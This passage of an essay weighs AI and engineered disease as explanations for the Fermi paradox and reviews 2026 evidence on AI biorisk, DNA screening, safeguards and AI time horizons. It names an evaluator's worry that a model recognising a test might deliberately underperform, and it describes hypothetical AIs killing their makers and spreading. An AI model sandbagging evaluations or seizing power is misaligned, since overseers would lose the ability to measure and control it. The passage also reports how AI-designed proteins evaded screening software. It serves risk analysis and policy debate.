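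Garrett's optimistic figures imply that about 100 million civilisations have arisen in the Milky Way. If other galaxies are similar and AI destroyed nearly all civilisations, fewer than about one in 100 trillion of those AIs can have expanded in this way.

### Machines that die with their makers

One reply is that the AI might be destroyed along with its makers. This would happen in Garrett's nuclear war between automated armies, and it might happen if an AI killed the workers it depended on. *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion* objects that AI is still a poor explanation for the absence of visible civilisations unless the machines destroy themselves or decide against expansion every time.

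An AI might also be clever enough to kill everyone but unable to run an economy afterwards. Killing might take little more than a persuasive system, a pathogen and a few human helpers. Ivliev lists six things that machines must be able to do before they can spread by themselves:

- plan and manage projects for long periods without people
- build and repair things with robots
- turn local ice, rock and metal into supplies
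- make critical parts, including some for computers
- keep computers running for centuries
- launch probes that have a fair chance of reaching nearby stars

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, gives a reason to think this gap could be real. He argues that language models suit the human social world but not the larger physical one, because they have no bodies to sense and act with. Such a system might talk people into a catastrophe long before it could run a mine.

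But the gap would have to exist on nearly every planet and last long enough for a disaster to happen. On Earth, companies are already trying to close it. Ivliev reports that SpaceX unveiled a satellite for AI computing in June 2026 and was planning a fleet of up to a million. An AI with long-term goals would also have good reason to wait until it could sustain itself.

The systems most likely to strike too early are therefore tools that people misuse, or AIs that do not plan far ahead. In those cases, whether the planet stayed silent would depend on whether the weapon left survivors who could rebuild, as it would if people had used the same weapon without AI. Dougan's machines, which stop working when their makers die out, would also leave a silent planet, but only if machines everywhere stayed that dependent on their makers.

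### Machines that stay at home

Perhaps the AI survives but has no reason to leave. One commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* imagined an AI instructed to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It might wire everyone's brain for constant pleasure, destroy the Sun and shut down, having followed its instructions. Another commenter replied that a system trying to make success as certain as possible would check that it had succeeded. Using few resources, it could send out probes in case the Sun had survived or aliens tried to restore it.

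An AI that killed its makers and then stayed in its own solar system would need a goal ambitious enough to make killing everyone worthwhile, yet modest enough for one solar system to satisfy. Such goals are possible. An AI whose only goal was to keep one computer running might kill everybody who could switch it off. But it would then have to protect the computer from asteroids, the ageing of its star and visitors from elsewhere, and a few distant outposts would help with all three. An AI that killed people to end suffering, as a commenter on Armstrong's post suggested, would have a reason to visit every other inhabited planet.

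In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* (2024), the astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio argue more generally that machines might stay at home. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* quotes their view that machines, which do not evolve by natural selection, "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". That may be true of many machines, but Hanson's argument that the descendants of colonists come to outnumber everyone else applies to any machine that copies itself. An AI could prevent this by tightly controlling every copy, but every other AI would have to do the same.

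In May 2026 the astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed in a Russian science newspaper that AI might lead civilisations to decide against expanding. As Ivliev summarises it, civilisations become too complex for their members to manage, so they hand more and more large decisions to AI. If the wish to fill the galaxy comes mainly from prestige and romance, a rational AI would see little point in doing so. This account doesn't require anyone to die, but the same lack of interest could also stop a hostile AI from expanding.

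Ivliev replies that what is rational depends on an agent's goals. An AI that values survival or knowledge has reason to keep a backup near another star, even if it has no wish for an empire. He writes the condition for sending one as:

pV > c

p is the chance of a disaster that would destroy everything at home, V is the value of surviving it, and c is the fraction of the civilisation's energy budget that the backups would use. By his figures, a ten-kilogram probe moving at 1 per cent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, or half a day's output from a large power station. Launching one a year would take at least one part in 14 million of the energy humanity uses now. Even if a civilisation valued its survival only as much as its whole energy budget (V = 1), a risk of 1 in a million would justify the launches.

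This calculation leaves out some drawbacks of sending probes. The engines would waste energy, and a distant copy might become a rival or attract something dangerous, so some AIs could reasonably decide against it. But Ivliev's argument requires only a few AIs to send probes, whereas Popov's explanation requires nearly all of them to refuse. Kipping notes that other researchers call relying on universal choices in this way the "monocultural fallacy". AIs might reason more alike than living species do, but they could still have very different goals.

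### Machines that spread quietly

Ivliev expects successful civilisations to send out small probes that hibernate for long periods, signal rarely and leave living planets alone. He does not expect them to enclose stars or be visible across the universe. If each probe made two or three others from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years. Astronomers on Earth would have little chance of seeing the probes or their activity from a distance.

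This reply is more plausible than expecting every AI to stay at home, because it allows the AI to expand. But several of Ivliev's reasons for restraint, such as protecting other biospheres, apply to a civilisation that still cares about life, so an AI that had just killed its makers would need some other reason to stay quiet.

Fear could give an AI a reason to hide. A commenter on the 2012 essay described a game in which 100 people in separate rooms each choose to expand or hide. One of them is the strongest, but nobody knows who. If the strongest player expands, that player wins a large prize and the rest get nothing. If the strongest player hides, everyone who hid gets a small prize and anyone who expanded gets nothing. When everyone else hides, expanding gives you a one-in-a-hundred chance of the large prize, so hiding is better on average if the small prize is worth more than a hundredth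 of the large one. An AI that cared mostly about survival might well hide.

Other commenters objected that it is hard to expand and hide at once, because using the energy of stars produces heat that others can see. An AI in hiding would have to give up most of the resources it might have killed its makers to get. It would also have to fear being noticed by a stronger neighbour more than missing the chance to destroy its neighbours while they were weak.

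### Machines that travel almost as fast as light

A fast enough AI could arrive soon after the first light from its expansion. If it starts D light-years away and travels at a fraction v of the speed of light, the warning time in years is:

warning = D × (1/v − 1)

The table ignores the expansion of the universe. The last column gives the share of the region reached by the AI's light that the machines have not yet reached. Observers could see the machines coming only from that part of the region.

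| Speed, as a share of light speed | Warning from 100,000 light-years away | Warning from 100 million light-years away | Region where someone could still watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900,000 years | 900 million years | 99.9% |
| 50% | 100,000 years | 100 million years | 87.5% |
| 90% | 11,000 years | 11 million years | 27% |
| 99% | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 3% |
| 99.9% | 100 years | 100,000 years | 0.3% |

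At the highest speed, very few civilisations would see the machines before being overrun. Reaching that speed would be difficult because a one-gram machine would carry as much energy as about 460,000 tons of TNT. It would also have to shed that energy to stop. One commenter on the 2012 essay observed that particle accelerators already push particles closer to the speed of light. A working machine, however, would also have to survive collisions with dust and gas on the way.

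Another commenter pointed out a more serious problem. If civilisations were common and usually ended in fast-moving AIs, the machines would have taken most planets long ago. Nearly all the civilisations that ever saw an empty sky would have lived before that happened, early in the universe's history, but we live fairly late. Kipping cites a star about 11 billion years old with five small planets, so rocky planets existed when the universe was under three billion years old. Allowing another 4.5 billion years for intelligence to evolve, as on Earth, the first civilisations could have arisen at least 6.5 billion years ago.

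According to Kipping's formula, expansions at close to the speed of light leave half the universe empty today if there is one per billion galaxies. One per million galaxies is a thousand times as many, so the empty share is one half to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 10^301.

Even if an infinite universe were mostly occupied, it would contain a few empty regions, and we could only find ourselves in one of them. Kipping accepts that our existence alone does not rule out such a universe. But our existing this late is evidence against it, because far more civilisations would have found themselves in empty regions billions of years ago than now.

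Hanson and colleagues call humanity early because they compare our date with the trillions of years for which small stars will burn. The commenter compared it with the time when civilisations first became possible, so the two views need not conflict. The model by Hanson and colleagues also relies on fast expansion to explain why we see nobody, but it works only if expanding civilisations are extremely rare. An AI that killed its makers and then spread would count as an expanding civilisation, so something other than AI must keep such civilisations rare.

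### What searches have covered

*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) lists four signs that a galaxy-wide civilisation might leave: radio or light beacons, waste heat from huge structures, objects in our solar system, and visitors on Earth. Nobody has definitely detected any of them.

Waste heat is the most useful sign for testing the AI explanation, because an AI that used a great deal of energy would produce it whether or not it tried to communicate. Ellery explains that a shell of solar collectors around a star would typically be at 200 to 400 kelvin and shine most strongly at wavelengths of about 10 to 20 micrometres. Astronomers have looked for such shells in data from two infrared satellites, IRAS and ISO, and found none. Dust around young stars and red giants can look very similar, so they could have mistaken a real shell for dust.

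Roger Griffith and colleagues extended the search to other galaxies in 2015 with NASA's WISE infrared telescope. They surveyed about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilisation could be turning more than 85 per cent of the starlight into waste heat. The figure could be more than half in only 50 of them, and ordinary dust can also produce that much infrared light.

A search of 100,000 galaxies found no civilisation using nearly all of its galaxy's starlight, which suggests that fewer than about one galaxy in 33,000 contains one. Kipping's limit of one expansion per million galaxies is much stricter because it relies on the machines not having reached us.

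The survey could easily have missed an AI that used a tenth of its galaxy's light. It could also have missed very cold machinery, since an object at 50 kelvin emits most strongly at about 58 micrometres, well beyond the longest wavelength WISE could observe. In a galaxy 200 million light-years away, nothing built in the past 200 million years would be visible yet. Ivliev accepts the result as evidence against conspicuous, galaxy-wide civilisations but not against machines that are harder to detect.

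Quiet machines would be easier to find in our solar system, where astronomers have hardly looked. Ivliev concludes from the lack of alien objects here that no old civilisation with autonomous space industry arose near enough to reach us, but he also says that searches for such objects are underdeveloped. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) also notes that much remains to be searched. It suggests searching images from a spacecraft orbiting the Moon with AI models that have already picked out debris from human missions there.

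Ellery thinks alien mining on asteroids would be hard to distinguish from natural processes. He suggests looking on the Moon instead for unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium, which nuclear reactors built from lunar materials might have left.

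## Could a pathogen kill every member of a species?

The main objection to AI as a late filter is that the machines could spread through space in their makers' place. Engineered disease avoids this objection, but it usually leaves survivors. If a few thousand people lived through a pandemic and their descendants rebuilt civilisation, the planet would be silent only for a while.

No pandemic in recorded history has come close to killing everyone. Death tolls for the older ones are rough estimates that historians still dispute.

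| Pandemic | Share of the population that died |
|---|---|
| Black Death in Europe, 1347–1351 | A third to a half |
| Epidemics among the peoples of the Americas after 1492 | Perhaps 90 per cent in a little over a century, together with war, forced labour and hunger |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 1 to 5 per cent of the world |
| Covid-19 | 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of the world |

The epidemics that followed European contact with the Americas are the most worrying case, because almost nobody there had any immunity to the new diseases. But the deaths came from many diseases over several generations, and conquest made it much harder for communities to recover.

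Other animals provide better evidence than human history of whether disease can wipe out a species, because no one would have survived to record a pandemic that killed all humans.

### Species that disease has wiped out

McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, cite a count in which only 31 of 833 animal and plant extinctions were attributed to disease. They think this is too low, because pathogens leave little trace and often strike species that are already declining for other reasons. In one of the few certain cases, a parasite killed the last known individuals of a Polynesian land snail species in a captive colony at London Zoo, but the species had already disappeared from the wild for other reasons.

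The best evidence that disease can wipe out a mammal species comes from two species of rat that lived only on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean. Black rats reached the island in 1899, and both native species had apparently vanished within a decade. Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008), in *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island*, tested museum specimens and found a blood parasite common in black rats in native rats collected after the black rats arrived, but not in earlier ones. People on the island had also reported many sick rats. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* (2013) calls this the only study good enough to identify disease as the primary cause of any mammal's extinction. But nobody can now test how deadly the parasite was to those rats.

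Amphibians have suffered far more. The chytrid fungus attacks their skin and kills them by upsetting their balance of salts and water. According to McCallum and colleagues, it has caused more than 70 extinctions and endangered about 500 species, more than any other pathogen of vertebrates. *Bioclimatic and anthropogenic variables shape the occurrence of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* gives 90 presumed extinctions but notes that other researchers dispute the figure. *Dynamics and genetics of a disease-driven species decline to near extinction* reports that the mountain chicken, a Caribbean frog, lost over 85 per cent of its population on Dominica in less than 18 months.

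The Christmas Island rats were vulnerable because they all lived in one place and had never been exposed to the parasite. Humans are much safer in the first respect because eight billion people are spread across every continent. The chytrid fungus is a more troubling precedent because it has killed off species across whole continents. The amphibian trade carried it around the world, much as air travel would carry a human disease. Tadpoles and some adult frogs also tolerate the infection, so the fungus persists in the water while more vulnerable species die out.

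### Why outbreaks usually leave survivors

Suppose each infected person at first passes a disease to three others. Once two-thirds of the people who could catch it have died or become immune, each case leads on average to one more, and after that the outbreak shrinks. In the standard model of an epidemic, about 6 per cent of people never catch such a disease. Out of eight billion people, nearly 480 million would survive, even if everyone who caught it died. The number would probably be higher in practice, because frightened people stay away from each other.

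McCallum and colleagues describe the same effect in animals. If a pathogen's spread depends on how crowded its hosts are, it dies out before the species does. They also explain how this protection can fail. The pathogen may persist in another species, such as frogs that tolerate it, or in water or soil. Its spread may depend little on crowding, as with sexually transmitted diseases and some diseases carried by insects. The host population may also become so small that chance events wipe it out.

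Isolation can protect people completely. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa closed its ports, and nobody there died of influenza. In neighbouring Western Samoa, where a ship from Auckland brought the disease ashore, about a fifth of the population died. In Hawaii, at least 12 bird species disappeared around 1900, when scientists first detected avian malaria on the islands. Several of the surviving species live only high in the mountains, a natural refuge where it is too cold for the disease to spread.

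Genetic differences also help some members of a species survive. About one in a hundred people of northern European descent has inherited strong resistance to most strains of HIV, a virus their ancestors never encountered. Tasmanian devils vary very little genetically, and a contagious cancer threatens them with extinction, but even they are rapidly evolving resistance to it. Humans also vary less genetically than chimpanzees do, but there are far more of us. If only one person in a million resisted a disease, 8,000 people would survive it.

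### Natural limits and deliberate design

Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, whether or not they kill. A strain that kills its hosts too quickly has less time to infect others, so milder strains often replace it. The diseases we know are therefore poor evidence of how deadly a disease could be. Someone trying to kill everyone would not need the pathogen to outlast its victims.

But a designer loses control once the pathogen starts to spread. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to destroy the country's rabbits. At first it killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected, and the population fell from perhaps 600 million to 100 million within two years. Milder strains then took over, the rabbits evolved resistance, and Australia still has many rabbits. Evolution does not always make a disease milder, and it may act too slowly to prevent extinction. It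 had time in Australia because the virus didn't reach every rabbit at once.

A designer also can't change where people live or remove every difference between their immune systems. This is partly why RAND's researchers thought an attacker would have to hunt down isolated communities as well, though they could not rule out extinction by disease.

### Mirror life

Design could also produce organisms that evolution never would. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. Mirror life would use the opposite form of every one of these molecules. Evolution works in small steps and can't reverse them all, so a mirror organism could come only from a laboratory, and nobody has made one.

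In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, warned against doing so. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules and might barely respond to mirror versions. In experiments, mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibody production. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them. Mirror bacteria might keep multiplying until they killed their host.

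Mirror bacteria might also thrive outdoors. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to eat them. They could feed on simple nutrients that have no handedness, which nature contains in large enough amounts to feed common bacteria. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out mirror bacteria spreading through many ecosystems and causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

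Such an organism would not die out as its human hosts became scarce, because it could live in soil or in other animals. Distance would also offer less protection, since animals could carry it to remote places. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) adds that most existing antibiotics would not work. It should be possible to develop new drugs and vaccines, but probably not to protect every affected species.

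Neither document predicts that everyone would die. Adamala and colleagues accept that countermeasures might give limited or local protection, and a few protected places might be enough for the species to survive.

It is unclear whether mirror bacteria would kill every member of a species. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop in Washington in September 2025 at which experts disagreed about the threat and said that important evidence was missing. They did not know whether mirror cells could survive in the wild, whether predators would eat them or how quickly immune systems would respond. Three speakers noted that right-handed amino acids, which mirror life would use, already exist in nature. Speakers also said that what we know about wild microbes comes from those that survived, while the fossil record contains many organisms that failed.

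The 2024 paper describes a plausible way for a microbe to escape the usual limits, but it doesn't estimate how likely this is and describes its own analysis as uncertain. Researchers can test parts of the argument safely, for example by studying how immune systems react to single mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

Scientists have so far responded mainly with voluntary restraint. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants related to building mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that the risks are not severe. Two scientists who co-wrote the 2024 paper said in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all work aimed at mirror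 bacteria had stopped. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reported in February 2026 that several American funders had refused to support such work.

Governments have been slower to act. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) asks the White House to lead a national strategy for governing biotechnology and uses mirror life as an example of a technology that may need rules before it exists. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND report from July, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) want the United States to promise never to develop it and to seek joint restraint with China. They also want work to proceed on laws and treaties, which take years. They argue that waiting for a warning is too dangerous, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

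In a poll of people who would do or regulate mirror-life research, described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*, 27 per cent wanted to prohibit research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms, 31 per cent opposed prohibition and 42 per cent were unsure. But 80 per cent thought governments should already be considering regulation. There is still some time. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) expect that scientists might be able to create mirror organisms in 10 to 30 years, but AI could shorten that.

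### After a near-total pandemic

What happens to the survivors decides whether the planet stays silent.

| Outcome | Who is left | How long the planet is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody, though other animals may survive | For good, unless another species develops technology |
| Permanent collapse | People who never regain advanced technology | For good, with the same exception once they die out |
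| Recovery | People who rebuild | Perhaps centuries, perhaps tens of thousands of years |

Humanity might be able to recover from very few survivors. A population with N breeding adults loses about 1/(2N) of its genetic variation in each generation. Over ten generations, the loss is about 10 per cent with 50 breeding adults and about 1 per cent with 500. Conservation biologists have long used 50 as a rough minimum for avoiding serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 for keeping enough variation to adapt, although some now want to double both figures. The total population would have to be larger, because not everyone has children.

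Very small groups of people have sometimes founded populations that grew. In 1790 fewer than 30 people, some Polynesian and the rest mutineers from the British ship *Bounty*, settled on Pitcairn Island in the Pacific. Most of the men soon died violently, yet by 1856 the island had nearly 200 inhabitants.

Where the survivors live may matter more than how many there are. A disease that spared one person in 10,000 at random would leave about a hundred people in a city of a million. Most survivors would have lost everyone they knew, and many in the countryside might never find another survivor. An island that kept the disease out would still have its families, farms and doctors.

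New Zealand, for example, grows far more food than its people eat and gets most of its electricity from renewable sources. But it imports all its refined fuel and most of its machinery, so it would become much poorer even if the disease never reached it. Hanson recommends purpose-built refuges, which could add protection but would work only if people were inside before the disease arrived. The refuges might have to stay sealed for generations to protect people from mirror bacteria.

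The population could then recover quickly compared with galactic timescales. A thousand people growing by 1 per cent a year would become a million in about 700 years and eight billion in about 1,600. At 0.05 per cent, roughly the growth rate of farming societies before industrialisation, they would take about 32,000 years to reach eight billion. Repeated attacks could prevent recovery, as in Cooper's simulation, but only while someone could still make the pathogens.

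Whether survivors could rebuild industry is harder to predict. A pandemic would leave buildings, tools, books and refined metal intact, so its survivors would have a better start than survivors of a nuclear war. About a trillion tons of known coal reserves also remain, though much of the coal that was easiest to mine is gone. But a few thousand people could not staff a chip factory, and they would lose the skills they didn't practise. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia, its few thousand inhabitants eventually stopped making bone tools. Some anthropologists attribute this to the small population, while others think the tools were no longer useful.

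Survivors would probably return to farming, because people invented it independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of each other. The Industrial Revolution began only once and then spread, so we can't tell how likely it was. Still, survivors would know that engines and electricity are possible, and they would have hundreds of thousands of years to try again, so the collapse would be permanent only if every attempt failed.

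### Whether intelligence would evolve again

Even if a technological species went extinct, another might later evolve on the same planet. Hanson argues that other animals could evolve technology in the billion years or more that Earth has left. He thinks other primates or mammals might do so, since human-level intelligence appeared soon after human-sized brains did. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only six or seven million years ago.

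Some evidence also suggests that intelligence like ours is hard to evolve. Australia and South America were separate from other continents for tens of millions of years, and neither produced a technological species of its own. If symbolic language is one of the rare steps in evolution, as Prokopenko and colleagues suggest, clever apes could live on Earth for a billion years without inventing radio.

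The table shows how much depends on this if a new technological species is equally likely to appear at any time in the next 1.1 billion years.

| Average wait for a new technological species | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 million years | Over 99.99% |
| 1 billion years | 67% |
| 10 billion years | 10% |
| 1 trillion years | 0.1% |

A disease confined to humans would leave the other apes alive, which makes it more plausible that another technological species would evolve after a short wait. Mirror bacteria might kill the other apes too. If these bacteria wiped out all animals, evolution would have to repeat a process that took roughly 600 million years on Earth, and there might be time to repeat it only once.

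Human extinction would permanently leave Earth without a technological civilisation only if technological intelligence rarely evolves. But if it rarely evolves here, it is probably rare on other planets too, and there would be fewer civilisations for disease to destroy.

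## What AI and biotechnology can do in 2026

We can only check on Earth whether dangerous power spreads as technology advances. If it does, we would expect AI to be helping more people do what only trained biologists could do before, which would raise Sotos's E, the number of actors able to end civilisation. We would also expect AI systems to be getting better at long, independent work faster than their developers learn to control them.

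### Whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory

The largest controlled trial on the first point found little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly chose 77 people to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

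Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. The models seemed to help most with growing human cells, where 69 per cent of people with them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without, though chance could explain the difference. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that a language model makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The plausible range is from 0.74, which would mean that the model makes success less likely, to 2.6.

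Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not know enough to spot such mistakes. People who used the models more were no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect. Experts and superforecasters had expected 12 per cent of people to finish without the models and 27 per cent with them.

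It is hard to tell from this how much AI would help a real attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and its stock of materials, separated the tasks and simplified some of them. Nobody had to make anything dangerous or get it to spread. An attack would be much harder in those respects. But an attacker could have some scientific training, helpers, newer models and years instead of eight weeks.

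Earlier trials mostly tested planning on paper. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams to plan fictional biological attacks and found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without a language model. In a small trial that Anthropic reported in 2025, people using its model Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on a planning task as people with only the internet. Anthropic had not determined that the model was dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards, but released it with them as a precaution. These results suggest that models have become better at helping people plan, but planning does not include the practical work that nearly everyone in the laboratory trial failed at.

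If AI raised E by the same factor of 1.4, a median civilisation lifetime of 700 years in Sotos's model would fall to 500. That would matter, but Sotos's own guesses at E differ by much more than a factor of 1.4. The trial also did not measure how many people could make a pathogen able to end civilisation, and that number might still be zero.

### Tests against expert virologists

Language models do far better on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and how to fix failed experiments, but excludes explicitly hazardous material. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, examined OpenAI's newest flagship model before its November release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent for human experts.

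Other developers' models also beat the experts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 52 per cent for both Beam and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a similar test about human pathogens, all 13 models it compares scored between 48 and 61 per cent, against 31 per cent for the experts.

These scores show that answers to difficult virology questions are now easy to get, but not that the person asking could use them. The models in the trial by Hong and colleagues had done better than experts on tests of this kind, yet participants who used them finished no more often than the other participants. An expert can notice a bad answer and ask a better question, so AI may help people with some training more than complete beginners. Neither a written test nor a trial with beginners measures that difference.

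SecureBio found that the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about three percentage points higher than its predecessor on the virology test but lower on two other biology tests, so it is not a sharp advance in biology. It was good at computer work. In testing, a version without safeguards rebuilt published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and the rebuilt tools reached between 78 and 107 per cent of the published performance.

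OpenAI rates the model's biological and chemical abilities as "High" but not "Critical". Under OpenAI's rules, a High model could give real help to someone with basic training in creating a known threat. A Critical model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or could carry out the whole process through laboratory equipment without human help. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the model is Critical but is not sure. He worries that a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly.

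OpenAI has also begun to test whether models can do research as well as answer questions about it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one exercise in which the model had to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments, and another in which it had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and plan how to check its work. A simulation is closer to an attack than a written exam is, but it leaves out the unexplained failures of real laboratory work, such as cells dying for no identifiable reason.

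### The first genomes designed by AI

Specialised AI can also design viruses. In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues, at Stanford University and the Arc Institute in California, reported the first complete viral genomes written by AI. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. The researchers used Evo, a model trained on the genomes of many organisms much as a language model is trained on text. Their template was a well-studied phage with only about 5,400 letters of DNA.

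They made and tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Some of these outcompeted the natural phage, and a mixture of them overcame bacteria that had become resistant to it. Doctors might use such phages to treat infections that no longer respond to antibiotics.

The experiment shows that AI can write a small working genome that evolution never produced, but not that it can design a pandemic. The virus behind covid-19 has a genome more than five times as long, and it has to survive the human immune system and pass between people. The team left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of Evo's training data. Skilled biologists also chose the designs and did the laboratory work, and about 95 per cent of the designs failed. Researchers can easily test hundreds of phages on dishes of bacteria, but nobody could measure in a laboratory how a new disease would spread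 around the world. If design improves, though, past pandemics will be an even worse guide to what attackers could make.

### DNA screening and the safeguards on AI

Laboratories usually buy long pieces of DNA from specialist companies. Many of these companies screen orders by comparing each one with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Companies began screening voluntarily. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision of the policy. Neither step required all suppliers worldwide to screen, so a determined buyer could look for one that does not.

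AI has made screening harder. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins could escape some screening software. The team worked with suppliers on an update that caught most of these proteins. SecureBio later tested whether AI agents could defeat commercial screening software. With its safeguards removed, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 70 per cent, slightly below its predecessor. Screening can still stop careless or unskilled buyers, but it can't be the only defence.

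AI companies have added their own defences. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate programs that monitor conversations and block whatever the model should have refused. With its normal safeguards on, GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request in the screening test. Before release, SecureBio, an outside tester, found that an early version without the separate programs refused only about 2 per cent. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied a version within weeks that refused all of them.

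Other weaknesses have lasted longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in the company's safeguards that was still open when it published its first risk report in February 2026. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it has raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low", and it now thinks it more likely that it has missed similar problems.

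Such safeguards also work only while a company controls access to its model. DeepSeek lets people download its models and run them on their own computers, where the company cannot block their requests. Its V4 Pro model scored about nine percentage points below GPT-6.2 Astra on the virology test, so limiting access to the best American models would withhold little of this knowledge.

### How long AI can work alone

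Taking control of a civilisation would require an AI to carry out long projects without help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures something close to this ability with a metric called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time that people with relevant expertise usually take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

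The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on harder tasks with answers that are easy to check. They found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's original estimate was about seven months, and the difference between the two becomes very large within two years:

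| Date | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| November 2027 | About 270 hours, or 7 working weeks | About 90 hours, or 2 working weeks |
| November 2028 | About 2,700 hours, or 16 months of work | About 290 hours, or 7 working weeks |

The length of the horizon is less certain than the direction of the trend. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every method tried. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true figure for November could be between 12 and 62 hours.

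Equal increases in the time horizon may not mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rose more steadily for tasks longer than half an hour, so this finding is not a reason to expect the current trend to stop.

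More importantly, the tests may not resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Real projects seldom start with the clearly defined task and fixed criteria for success that tests usually have.

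METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were asked to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Taking over the world would require a great deal of judgement, and nobody could practise it thousands of times and check the answer. This is some reason to think AI's ability to seize power lags well behind its ability to write software. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks requiring judgement too.

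### The forecast that AI will automate its own development in 2027

AI could improve much faster if it took over AI research. METR's staff spent months at Anthropic investigating how far this had gone. They estimated that the company was progressing at about twice the historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. They would not have been surprised by any total speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

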